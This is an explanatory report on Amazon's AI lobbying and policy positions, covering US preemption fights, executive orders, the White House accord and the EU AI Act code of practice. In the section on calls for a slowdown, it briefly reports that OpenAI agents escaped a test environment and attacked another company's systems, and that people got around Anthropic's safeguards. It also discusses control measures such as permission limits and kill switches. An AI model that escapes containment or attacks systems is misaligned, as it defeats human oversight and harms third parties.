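# Amazon's AI policy positions and lobbying in the United States and Europe

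## What does Amazon have at stake in AI regulation, and what does it say it wants?

Amazon is an American retail and technology company. Its most profitable business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing power to other companies, including for training and running artificial intelligence (AI). Amazon also trains AI models, designs chips for them, sells access to models from other firms, and has invested in two of those firms, Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments in Washington, Brussels and the US states have proposed or passed many AI rules since 2023. Amazon tries to influence these rules in its own name and through trade associations, which companies fund to lobby on their behalf.

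Most of these rules apply to companies in one particular role, such as training a model or deploying it. Amazon plays almost every role, so nearly all AI rules affect it.

### Amazon's roles and the rules that bear on them

Amazon makes most of its operating profit from AWS. Amazon (2026) reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from a year earlier and equivalent to $184 billion a year. AWS brought in less than a quarter of the company's sales that quarter but $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating profit. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, projected that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

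In February 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. In the twelve months to September, it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, net of sale proceeds and incentives, up from $116 billion in the previous twelve months. Amazon attributed the increase primarily to AI. The spending was $42.4 billion more than the $168.3 billion its operations generated.

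Amazon makes its own family of general-purpose models, called Nova. A unit devoted to artificial general intelligence does much of the research. In a staff note that Amazon published, Jassy put Pieter Abbeel, a co-founder of the robotics company Covariant, in charge of the unit's team that builds the base model. Rules for model makers apply to this part of the company. For example, the EU AI Act requires Amazon to publish a summary of the content it used to train a general-purpose model. Following a voluntary EU code of practice is one way for model makers to show that they comply.

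Amazon also sells its rivals' models through Bedrock, an AWS service that offers OpenAI's GPT-6 models, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok alongside Amazon's own Nova. Amazon said that the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) passing through Bedrock had grown nearly seventeenfold in a year. Rules for cloud providers and model distributors apply to this business. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train certain large models. Bedrock also recently added Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A US restriction on Chinese models would therefore remove products that Amazon sells, while reducing competition for a lab that sells only its own models.

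Amazon designs its own AI chips, called Trainium. Most AI developers write their code in PyTorch, a programming toolkit, and moving that code to an unfamiliar chip used to mean rewriting and rechecking it. Schultz (2026), in *Amazon opens its AWS Trainium AI chips to every PyTorch developer*, described Amazon software that reduces the move to a single configuration change. Export limits matter to Amazon as both a chip designer and a buyer of other companies' chips, because a licence requirement can determine whether AWS may install advanced processors in a data centre abroad.

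In the United States, the harder constraint may be electricity. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate power markets, rejected a plan for a Pennsylvania nuclear plant to send more power directly to an Amazon data centre next door. Where to build data centres has since become an election issue too. Voters "overwhelmingly rejected" the aggressive building of data centres, according to Bensinger (2026) in *Amazon’s AWS CEO says engineering, not kill switches, is path to AI*.

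Amazon's investments expose it to rules aimed at other companies. It committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and in the third quarter of 2025 alone it booked a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on its Anthropic investments. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, so its share price now reflects what investors expect regulation to cost it. AWS is also Anthropic's primary training partner, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*. A law that made Anthropic train less could therefore hurt both the value of Amazon's stake and its cloud sales. Competition law is the more direct concern. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Amazon, Anthropic and several other companies to provide information on their partnerships.

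Amazon also uses AI itself, in its shops and in its voice assistant Alexa, which runs partly on the company's own models, according to Reuters' *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026). Rules for deployers (organisations that use AI systems) apply to these uses and to those of AWS's customers. AWS sells agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for work such as recruiting. The EU AI Act classes recruitment tools as high-risk and requires employers to assign people to oversee them.

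These interests can conflict. Under a rule that puts the burden on whoever trained a model, Amazon would be responsible for Nova but not for any other model on Bedrock. Putting the same burden on deployers would instead affect AWS's customers and Amazon's own shops.

### From voluntary commitments to a safety framework

Amazon's first formal promises on AI safety were voluntary. In July 2023 it joined six other companies in commitments brokered by the Biden White House. They promised to test models for security risks before release, with outside experts taking part, and to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Amazon was among sixteen companies that promised to publish safety frameworks, each naming the level of risk the company considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its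 risk below that level.

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. Frontier models are the most capable that exist at a given time. The framework sets "critical capability thresholds", levels of ability at which a model could seriously help someone trying to cause great harm, for instance with biological weapons or cyberattacks. In a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Amazon said it runs tests meant to draw out the most a Nova model can do, compares the results with the thresholds, and puts safeguards in place before deploying any model that reaches one.

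Deployment is the decisive moment in that procedure. The Seoul promise went further on paper because it also covered development, so a company might have to stop building a model even if it had no plans to release it. That difference mattered little in 2025 but was close to the centre of the dispute by September 2026.

### The calls for a slowdown and Amazon's reply

The trigger was a series of incidents, which the commentator Millar (2026) recounts in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. In July OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of a model in what was supposed to be a secure test environment. Its agents had worked together to break out and then attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 8 September a researcher at Anthropic resigned over the industry's attitude to safety. Two days later Anthropic described how people had repeatedly got around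 its safeguards, in some cases to carry out cyberattacks.

On the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in which he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Millar picked out two reasons. One was that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it. The other was that today's models already behave differently enough from what their makers intend that they could do catastrophic damage if they were more capable. If that is right, people are safe partly because the models are weak, and each improvement in capability reduces that protection. Slowing down would give safety research time to catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the call.

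The heads of both AI labs in which Amazon had invested were now asking for slower progress, but Amazon did not join them. On 17 September a spokesperson told Reuters, "We don't see it as a choice between progress and safety." The company said labs should release models only once they are safe and fully tested, and it warned of risks "if that doesn't happen collectively". This was Amazon's first public statement in the dispute, according to *亚马逊首次公开回应AI安全争论* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

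In the statement, Amazon also favoured safeguards worked out with government, the closest it came in this debate to asking for public rules. A statute would meet this request, but so would a voluntary arrangement such as the White House accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed twelve days later.

Amazon's statement does not fully answer Amodei. Testing before release governs when a model reaches the public, but it does not limit what a lab builds or runs on its own premises. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so a rule about release would not have stopped them. Amazon's position does have the practical advantage that an outsider can check whether a company tested a model before selling it, while "slow the pace" has no unit of measurement and would need competitors to agree on one. Emergency stops raise a similar difficulty. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*,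 Hall described experts trying to work out what such a stop would involve and who would decide to use it.

### Garman's case for engineering

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, gave a fuller answer in a blog post of about 1,300 words on 23 November 2026. In a passage quoted by Bensinger, he wrote that trust "isn't built by making promises about our intentions"; it comes from systems that control outcomes whatever is running inside them. His argument starts from AWS's cloud business, where customers who have no reason to trust one another share machines, and AWS has long kept them apart without having to know what their software does. Garman wanted the same approach for AI, which would mean assuming that a model may misbehave and building its surroundings so that it can do little damage.

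Garman then discussed kill switches, which shut an AI system down in an emergency. He compared them to a car's emergency brake, which drivers are glad to have, though they rely on the ordinary brakes, steering and suspension to keep them safe on every trip. The comparison leaves room for a kill switch as a last resort, but Garman objected to treating it as the main protection.

The most specific proposal was to limit an agent's permissions. "At most, an agent should inherit the permissions of the human operating it," Garman wrote, and in many cases it should have far fewer. For example, if a customer-service clerk may refund up to $200 and may read but not change a customer's address, an agent working for that clerk could do no more than that, and a cautious employer might cap its refunds at $50. The agent could not empty the company's account, however badly it misread a request, as long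 as the system enforced the limit and the agent found no way around it.

To deal with that proviso, Garman also said developers should stress-test the controls they place on models, because the software sometimes acts in unexpected ways. He said labs should monitor their models continuously and step in when one moves outside its limits. The monitoring is meant to catch gaps in the controls that testing missed.

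All of this is advice to companies. In Bensinger's account of the essay, Garman does not ask for a statute, a regulator or a licence, even for the limit on permissions, which a legislature could fairly easily write into law. Garman also warned that "hype" about AI safety could distract leaders from building software that behaves responsibly. Yet in Bensinger's paraphrase, he accepted that responsible work might include halting production of new models, even while others released theirs with poor testing or weak safeguards. That is a larger concession than Amazon made in September, but it still leaves the decision to each company. Moore (2026), in *'Get the foundation right'*, reported that Garman also urged corporate customers to be bold in deploying AI.

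A week later, at AWS's annual conference in Las Vegas, Garman launched a product that fits this argument. AWS Greenlight puts fixed controls on agents and uses automated reasoning, which proves by logic that a rule holds in every case. Mzekandaba (2026) reported the arithmetic behind it in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. If an agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps, the mistakes are independent, and a single mistake spoils the job, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without one is 0.999^1,000, or about 37% (Garman said "about 35%"). To finish such a job 99 times in 100, the agent could make only roughly one mistake in every 100,000 steps.

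The calculation is a good argument for fixed controls, since a rule that blocks a forbidden payment every time stays reliable over a thousand attempts. But it applies only to accidental mistakes that somebody thought to write a rule against. Amodei was worried about systems that become able to defeat the controls around them. OpenAI's agents worked together to escape an environment built to contain them. Garman could fairly reply that the environment was badly engineered and that stress tests exist to find such faults. Whether that reply is good enough depends on whether the people who build the controls can improve them as fast as the models improve, and Amodei and Garman disagree about that.

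## What has Amazon sought from Congress and the White House?

Amazon wants the federal government to take the lead on AI rules. Trade associations it belongs to have gone further and asked for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. How far Amazon shares that aim became important in 2025, when the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years.

A year earlier, Amazon had argued in its own *Advancing US regulatory leadership for AI in 2024* that AI policy should be federal "to avoid a patchwork of state regulations" and should vary with the sector and the risk. It also wanted regulation to make other companies develop AI responsibly, as it said it already did. Amazon was asking for federal rules, but it did not go as far as asking for preemption of state laws, because federal and state laws on the same subject can often coexist.

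### The AI Action Plan submissions

In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, a list of policies meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. The government's collection, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, contains 10,068 replies.

In its submission, Amazon asked for simpler approval of nuclear projects and power lines, access to chips, international standards, and training for workers, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI*. It also urged federal agencies to move from their own ageing data centres to the cloud, which would bring business to AWS. On state law, Amazon expressed concern about a "growing patchwork of approaches to AI regulation" but did not explicitly ask for preemption, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and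 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz did ask for it, while Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention it.

TechNet (2025), a trade association whose members include Amazon, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, was more direct. It proposed that companies and the government share what they learn about national security threats, in exchange for federal rules that would preempt restrictive state ones. It also suggested a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted". Under its proposal, states could still deal with high-risk consumer uses that no existing law covered.

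That division would suit Amazon's mix of businesses fairly well. It would shield Nova from state rules on training the most capable models, while AWS's customers might still face state rules on uses such as hiring. But TechNet's text is weak evidence of what any one member wants. Anthropic is also a member, and its chief executive publicly opposed a moratorium three months later.

In its *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), AI Progress, another group that counts Amazon as a member, stressed the role of existing copyright law in fostering innovation.

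Amazon welcomed the finished plan when the White House published it in July 2025. The company repeated its main argument, that the United States had to prioritise energy and infrastructure for data centres, and cited its own plan to invest $20 billion in Pennsylvania.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ban on state AI rules to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Brown and O'Brien (2025) reported in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* that the clause surprised people who follow the industry and outraged state governments. Under the text quoted in ITPro's *A decade-long ban on AI laws is a “terrible idea” for everyone*, no state could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. A state could not, for example, enforce a law that required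 safety tests for AI models. PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress* describes exceptions for state laws that made AI easier to deploy or that streamlined permits and zoning.

The House text was far broader than TechNet's proposal, which sought to pause laws on the development of frontier models until national standards existed. The House text covered nearly every kind of AI and would have run for ten years even if Congress never set a standard.

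The main evidence that Amazon supported the ban comes from reporters. On 18 June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for large technology companies, including Amazon, were urging the Senate to adopt it. One of them, former congressman Chip Pickering, heads the trade association INCOMPAS and lobbied for the ban on behalf of members including Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to the summary in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. An unnamed lobbyist told Obsolete that the big companies all wanted the ban but avoided asking for it themselves, for fear of looking greedy. Amazon did not respond when Obsolete asked for comment.

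On 10 June Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, said that regulation "tends to retard progress" and that industry should work out the right standards, led by its customers. His remarks are consistent with support for the INCOMPAS campaign, but he was talking about regulation in general, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Security Chief Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation* (2025). They are also hard to reconcile with Amazon's 2024 request for rules that would bind other companies. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that Amazon was at least content with the campaign. It does not show whether the company wanted a ten-year ban with no accompanying federal rules or would have preferred something closer to TechNet's version.

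The bill passed the House by one vote. In the Senate it could pass by a simple majority, but only if each provision was closely enough related to the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to $500 million in new money for broadband. A state that took any of it would have to stop enforcing its AI laws, and if it broke the condition it could also lose its share of an existing $42.5 billion fund. This put the most pressure on rural states with small budgets, many of them Republican. Obsolete calculated that Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the larger fund, but that the money equalled 22% of Montana's state budget and 0.3% of New York's.

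Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. A late amendment cut it to five years and was meant to exempt laws on child safety and on people's likenesses, but the deal still failed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

By August the industry was trying again, with OpenAI, Meta and Google pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). That article connects Amazon to the effort only through its membership of Chamber of Progress, another trade association. In October TechNet repeated its call for a single federal approach. *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation* (Nusca, 2025) reports that in November Trump proposed barring states from regulating AI companies, and that Senator Josh Hawley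 and Governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders publicly opposed him. Supporters hoped to attach the ban to the annual defence bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

### The patchwork argument

Supporters of preemption argue that states are passing many different AI laws and that companies operating nationally have to follow all of them. They say compliance costs more than the laws' protection is worth, and that Congress could regulate AI better.

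TechNet supported the claim about numbers by citing nearly 700 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024. Most bills never become law, so that figure exaggerates the burden. But the consumer group Public Citizen found that the moratorium would probably have displaced more than 200 laws, which is still a lot for a company's lawyers to track.

It is less clear how hard the laws are to follow. NetChoice (2025), another trade association, wrote of "impossible compliance burdens". Strictly, compliance is impossible only if one state requires what another forbids. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for an example and got none. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state legislation contained 57 definitions of AI, but laws can define AI differently without contradicting each other. The laws themselves often resolve apparent conflicts. For instance,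 Colorado requires employers to keep hiring data to prove that they did not discriminate. California lets people have their data deleted, but makes an exception for data that another law requires a company to keep.

A company can usually follow the strictest law everywhere. Supporters of preemption object that this lets California or New York set policy for the whole country. Their objection is reasonable, and working through 57 definitions would cost money even if none of them conflicted. That cost is hardest on small firms, and NetChoice argued that start-ups were delaying their AI plans because they were uncertain about the rules. Amazon itself can bear the cost, but many small firms build their products on AWS.

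The attorneys general and consumer groups were most concerned about the protections people would lose. A bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general warned that the moratorium would nullify laws against AI-generated explicit material, deceptive deepfakes, automated phone scams and algorithms that set discriminatory rents. TechNet answered that existing law already bans much harmful conduct, whatever tools people use. This argument is strong for fraud, which is illegal with or without AI. It is weaker for faked sexual images, because many older laws covered only real photographs, and it barely addresses safety testing, which general consumer law does not require of AI developers.

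Congress's record gives states little reason to wait. California state senator Scott Wiener pointed out that his state passed a data privacy law in 2018 despite similar warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and that six years later there was still no national one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because it would keep states from acting while setting no national policy. Even Representative Jay Obernolte, who promoted the moratorium in the House, had said in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". OpenAI's Sam Altman, arguing the industry's side, said that different rules in each state would be "a real mess" and that years of detailed rule-making could not keep up with the technology. But slow rule-making is a problem for a federal regulator too. TechNet's milder version, a moratorium that lasts until Congress adopts standards,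 would never end if Congress adopted none.

The patchwork argument is therefore a reasonable argument for a national standard but a poor one for the 2025 moratorium, which did not include a standard. Amazon argued for a national standard under its own name, but reporters linked it to a campaign for a ban without one.

### Three executive orders

Presidents have also set AI policy without Congress. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In 2024 Amazon praised the administration for "taking critical first steps" by assigning AI work to federal agencies, apparently referring to this order.

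Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and called for the AI Action Plan in its place, Government Technology reported. The revocation helped AWS in one respect, by removing the basis for the reporting duty that the Commerce Department had proposed for cloud companies in 2024. It is unclear whether Amazon commented on the revocation, but it took part in the consultation that followed and welcomed the result.

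In December 2025, after Congress had again declined to act, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order cannot repeal state laws, which remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for large developers of frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will apply to Amazon if any Nova model meets its definition of a frontier model. The order had the same goal as the INCOMPAS campaign but would take longer to achieve it. Amazon's position on the order is unclear.

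A June 2026 order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It expressly did not require licensing. The arrangement is consistent with Amazon's September statement, which called for full testing before release. It could also delay the arrival of OpenAI and Anthropic models on Amazon's Bedrock by up to a month if those companies hold them back for government access. It is unclear whether Amazon takes part.

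### The White House accord

The incidents of summer 2026 and the calls for a slowdown led to another voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

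1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models do not break into other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
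4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has no penalties or timeline, as Stan (2026) noted in *‘This is a start’*. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law, but Basu (2026) judged in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that for now the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's safety failures.

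Amazon did not sign, although its founder, Jeff Bezos, was at the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text. *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also lists him among those who met Trump. Bezos no longer runs Amazon, so his presence is weak evidence of the company's view. Microsoft did not sign either, though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended. According to Stan, Zuckerberg had circulated a draft before the lunch and Huang had helped gather support among the guests. It is unclear why Amazon did not sign or whether it intends to.

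Amazon's absence from the accord is a little surprising, because the accord was an attempt at the collective action and cooperation with government that Amazon had favoured earlier that month. Nvidia signed, so the accord was open to companies best known for supplying other people's AI projects. But signing would have committed Amazon to more than the pre-release tests in its own safety framework. The accord also covers training and involves an outside auditor and the board.

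Not signing the accord probably made little practical difference. The signatories already took or had promised some of the steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told them he doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith, given the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. If Congress wrote the four steps into law, Amazon would probably have to follow them whether or not it had signed.

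### The GAIN AI Act

Amazon reportedly sought more federal intervention through one bill, the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have required makers of advanced AI chips to serve American buyers before selling to China and certain other countries. In November 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that AWS officials had privately told Senate staff they supported it, while Microsoft backed it in public. The Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out of the final bill in December 2025.

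AWS had a commercial interest in the bill. It buys large numbers of Nvidia's processors, and the bill would have put it ahead of Chinese customers when supplies ran short. The bill would have done little harm to Amazon's own Trainium business, because Amazon mainly rents those chips out through its cloud. Nvidia, which had far more to lose, opposed the bill. It raised its lobbying budget from $640,000 to $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Trump relaxed the limits on its sales to China in July 2025 and again in December.

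Amazon's reported support for the GAIN AI Act suggests that the company did not lobby against all regulation, despite Schmidt's complaint about "regulation of any kind." The bill would have regulated the companies that sell chips to Amazon, while the state laws that INCOMPAS fought could have regulated Amazon itself.

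## How has Amazon dealt with the EU AI Act and its code of practice?

In Europe, Amazon already operates under a single AI law covering a large market, which is what it asked Congress for. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, takes effect in stages and applies in all 27 EU countries. Amazon has signed the voluntary code of practice that goes with it. Amazon's own requests mostly concern how authorities enforce the Act, while its trade associations have gone further and asked for delays.

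### The duties in the Act

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the uses people make of them. Nova is a general-purpose AI model, meaning that it can do many different tasks and other companies can build it into their products. Under Article 53, every provider of such a model must:

- document how it built and tested the model, and show regulators the documents on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
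- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders opt out of having their work mined for data;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. Providers must test whether the model can be made to misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Meta (2025) objected in a consultation reply that some newer models roughly match the reasoning of the leading ones with far less computation. However, the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and providers can contest the presumption. It is unclear whether any Nova model counts as having systemic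 risk.

The Act also lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The supplier of a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, check its data and design it so that people can oversee it.

### Nova and Claude on Bedrock

A German retailer building a tool on Bedrock to rank job applicants could use Nova, which Amazon (2025) began offering with processing in Stockholm, Frankfurt, Ireland and Paris. Amazon would then have to meet the duties in Article 53, and those in Article 55 if the model had systemic risk. These duties apply from a model's release, except that Amazon has until August 2027 to comply for models released before 2 August 2025.

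If the retailer chose Anthropic's Claude instead, Anthropic would have those duties. Hosting another company's model does not make Amazon its provider, but modifying the model heavily could. Commission guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that is another 10^25, far more than most companies would use to adapt a model. The same test applies to AWS's customers, and AWS's *Navigating EU AI Act requirements for LLM fine-tuning on Amazon SageMaker AI* explains how to track their computation.

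With either model, the retailer would be responsible for the ranking tool because it built the high-risk system. Amazon would have to agree in writing with the retailer on what information and technical help it would give. If AWS sold the retailer a finished recruiting agent, AWS would take on the supplier's duties, even if the agent ran on Claude.

Other companies' failure to comply is therefore mostly a commercial risk for Amazon. If the Commission ordered one of their models off the European market, Amazon could no longer offer it there but would not owe the developer's fine.

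### What Amazon asked for

Amazon's clearest request is for fewer regulators. The Act leaves much of its enforcement to national governments, which can divide the work among several authorities. In June 2024 AWS declared in Germany's lobbying register that it wanted countries to apply the Act as uniformly as possible, with one central contact point for all AI requirements, including those outside the Act. The entry, Lobbyregister's *Umsetzungsgesetze zum europäischen AI Act* (2026), was still current two years later. Amazon's main German lobbying entity took the same position in Lobbyregister's *Amazon Deutschland Services GmbH* (2026).

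This is a milder version of the patchwork argument Amazon made in the United States. Here Amazon does not ask the EU to remove any protection, and a company dealing with a single authority could still face strict enforcement.

In its 2025 brochure *Building a Strong and Competitive EU*, Amazon said the AI Act and other digital laws had together created a "complex, duplicative, and sometimes even conflicting" environment. It asked for less reporting, more consistent enforcement and the use of international standards. It also wanted clearer guidance on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, "without reopening the regulation itself".

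Amazon's position on the GDPR then changed. On 18 November 2025, it told the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that it would welcome amendments to make AI training easier, according to minutes published by the EDPS (2026). Training data often contains personal information, so developers need a legal ground for using it. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR on 19 November. Amazon may still have preferred guidance in principle but wanted a say in a revision that was coming anyway.

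Euronews (2025) counted 66 meetings between members of the European Parliament and Amazon in the year to June 2025, ten of them with AWS, and the AI Act was among the main subjects. Parliament had withdrawn the access badges of Amazon's lobbyists in February 2024, after the company failed to attend hearings and site visits about workers' rights, but members could still meet them online or elsewhere. The count does not show what Amazon asked members to change. It is also unclear what Amazon itself sought while Parliament and the member states were negotiating the Act.

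### What the code asks of a signatory

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice, with input from more than 1,000 participants, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission published the three-chapter code on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began.

The transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation the Act requires. Signatories record details such as a model's design, training data and energy use, and keep the form up to date. They give some of this information to companies that build on the model, and regulators can request the rest.

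The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) noted that the copyright chapter contains five measures. Signatories must have a copyright policy, collect only material they can lawfully access, and obey machine-readable opt-outs, such as a website's instructions to automated crawlers. They must also take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and give rights holders a way to complain.

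The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. It requires a signatory to set the levels of risk it will accept, test the model against them and send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, before release. Four risks always require assessment:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
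- harmful manipulation of people;
- loss of human control over the model.

Signatories must report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

Unlike Amazon's own safety framework, the code lets a regulator ask to see the test results, covers risks during development, and normally calls for independent outside evaluators. In these respects it resembles the White House accord, which Amazon did not sign.

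### Amazon's signature

Amazon was among the first 26 signatories of the code of practice, Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025. It accepted all three chapters. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists Amazon among 21 full signatories, and lists xAI as having signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Amazon's reasons for signing the code are unclear. In June 2025, AWS's *Building trust in AI* had expressed support for the Act's goal and pointed to the company's early signature of the AI Pact, an earlier set of voluntary pledges. It also urged customers to work out their own duties. That shows a general willingness to cooperate but does not explain why Amazon signed the code.

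Google was more open about its doubts. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google said the final version was better than the first but that the Act and the code could still slow AI development in Europe. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced in July that the company would not sign, as News From The States reported, and argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. In October Meta asked the Commission to pause the whole Act and delete its rules for general-purpose models, which goes much further than Amazon's recorded requests.

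Signing the code makes it easier for a company to prove that it complies with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. The European Commission checks mainly whether a signatory is following the code, and it promised to treat early gaps as good-faith delays. Companies that do not sign must show compliance another way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the code's. The Commission warned that they may also face more requests for information and for access to their models. A signatory can withdraw at any time.

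Amazon must still comply with the Act after signing the code, which does not cover its duties for high-risk systems or protect it from copyright lawsuits. Amazon's signature also does not cover other developers' models on Bedrock. Moonshot AI and Z.ai, for example, have models on Bedrock but are not on the Commission's list of signatories.

Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the code consistently. This probably gives them an early view of how the office interprets vague passages. The taskforce cannot rewrite the code by itself. The AI Office reviews the text at least every two years and invites signatories to sign any new version.

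### Did industry weaken the code?

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the drafting of the code and concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and used them to weaken the rules, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The groups named Amazon among the companies with privileged access, along with Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*.

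There is less evidence about Amazon than about Meta. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach". Amazon's invitations to meetings do not show that it made the same demands. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) describes how some participants praised the process as inclusive but found it too fast and technical to follow. That speed and complexity favour companies with large policy teams, even without special access.

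The more serious charge is that the code's drafts weakened the Act. In March 2025 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the Act's rules on systemic risk, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They objected to making assessment voluntary for some risks, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. The final code met this objection only in part, since it requires signatories to consider such risks but does not include them among the four that always need a full assessment. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, said that drafters had secured important protections for fundamental rights and copyright, but that model providers had "obtained important concessions", as quoted in IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general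 purpose AI code of practice*.

Industry groups thought the final code was still too demanding. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, said the code put a disproportionate burden on AI providers, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Amazon signed the code three weeks later, so the association's complaint doesn't reliably show what Amazon was willing to accept.

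Whether the code goes beyond the Act depends partly on what counts as a new duty. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the code's assurance that it guides providers on their duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones". But the code normally requires outside evaluators, while Article 55 requires testing without expressly requiring them, so Meta's objection has some force on that point. Still, Article 55 is so general that any useful guide to it would have to add detail, and a company that dislikes the detail can comply another way.

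### Enforcement and the digital omnibus

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and have a model withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amazon's sales exceed $600 billion a year, so its maximum fine would be more than $18 billion.

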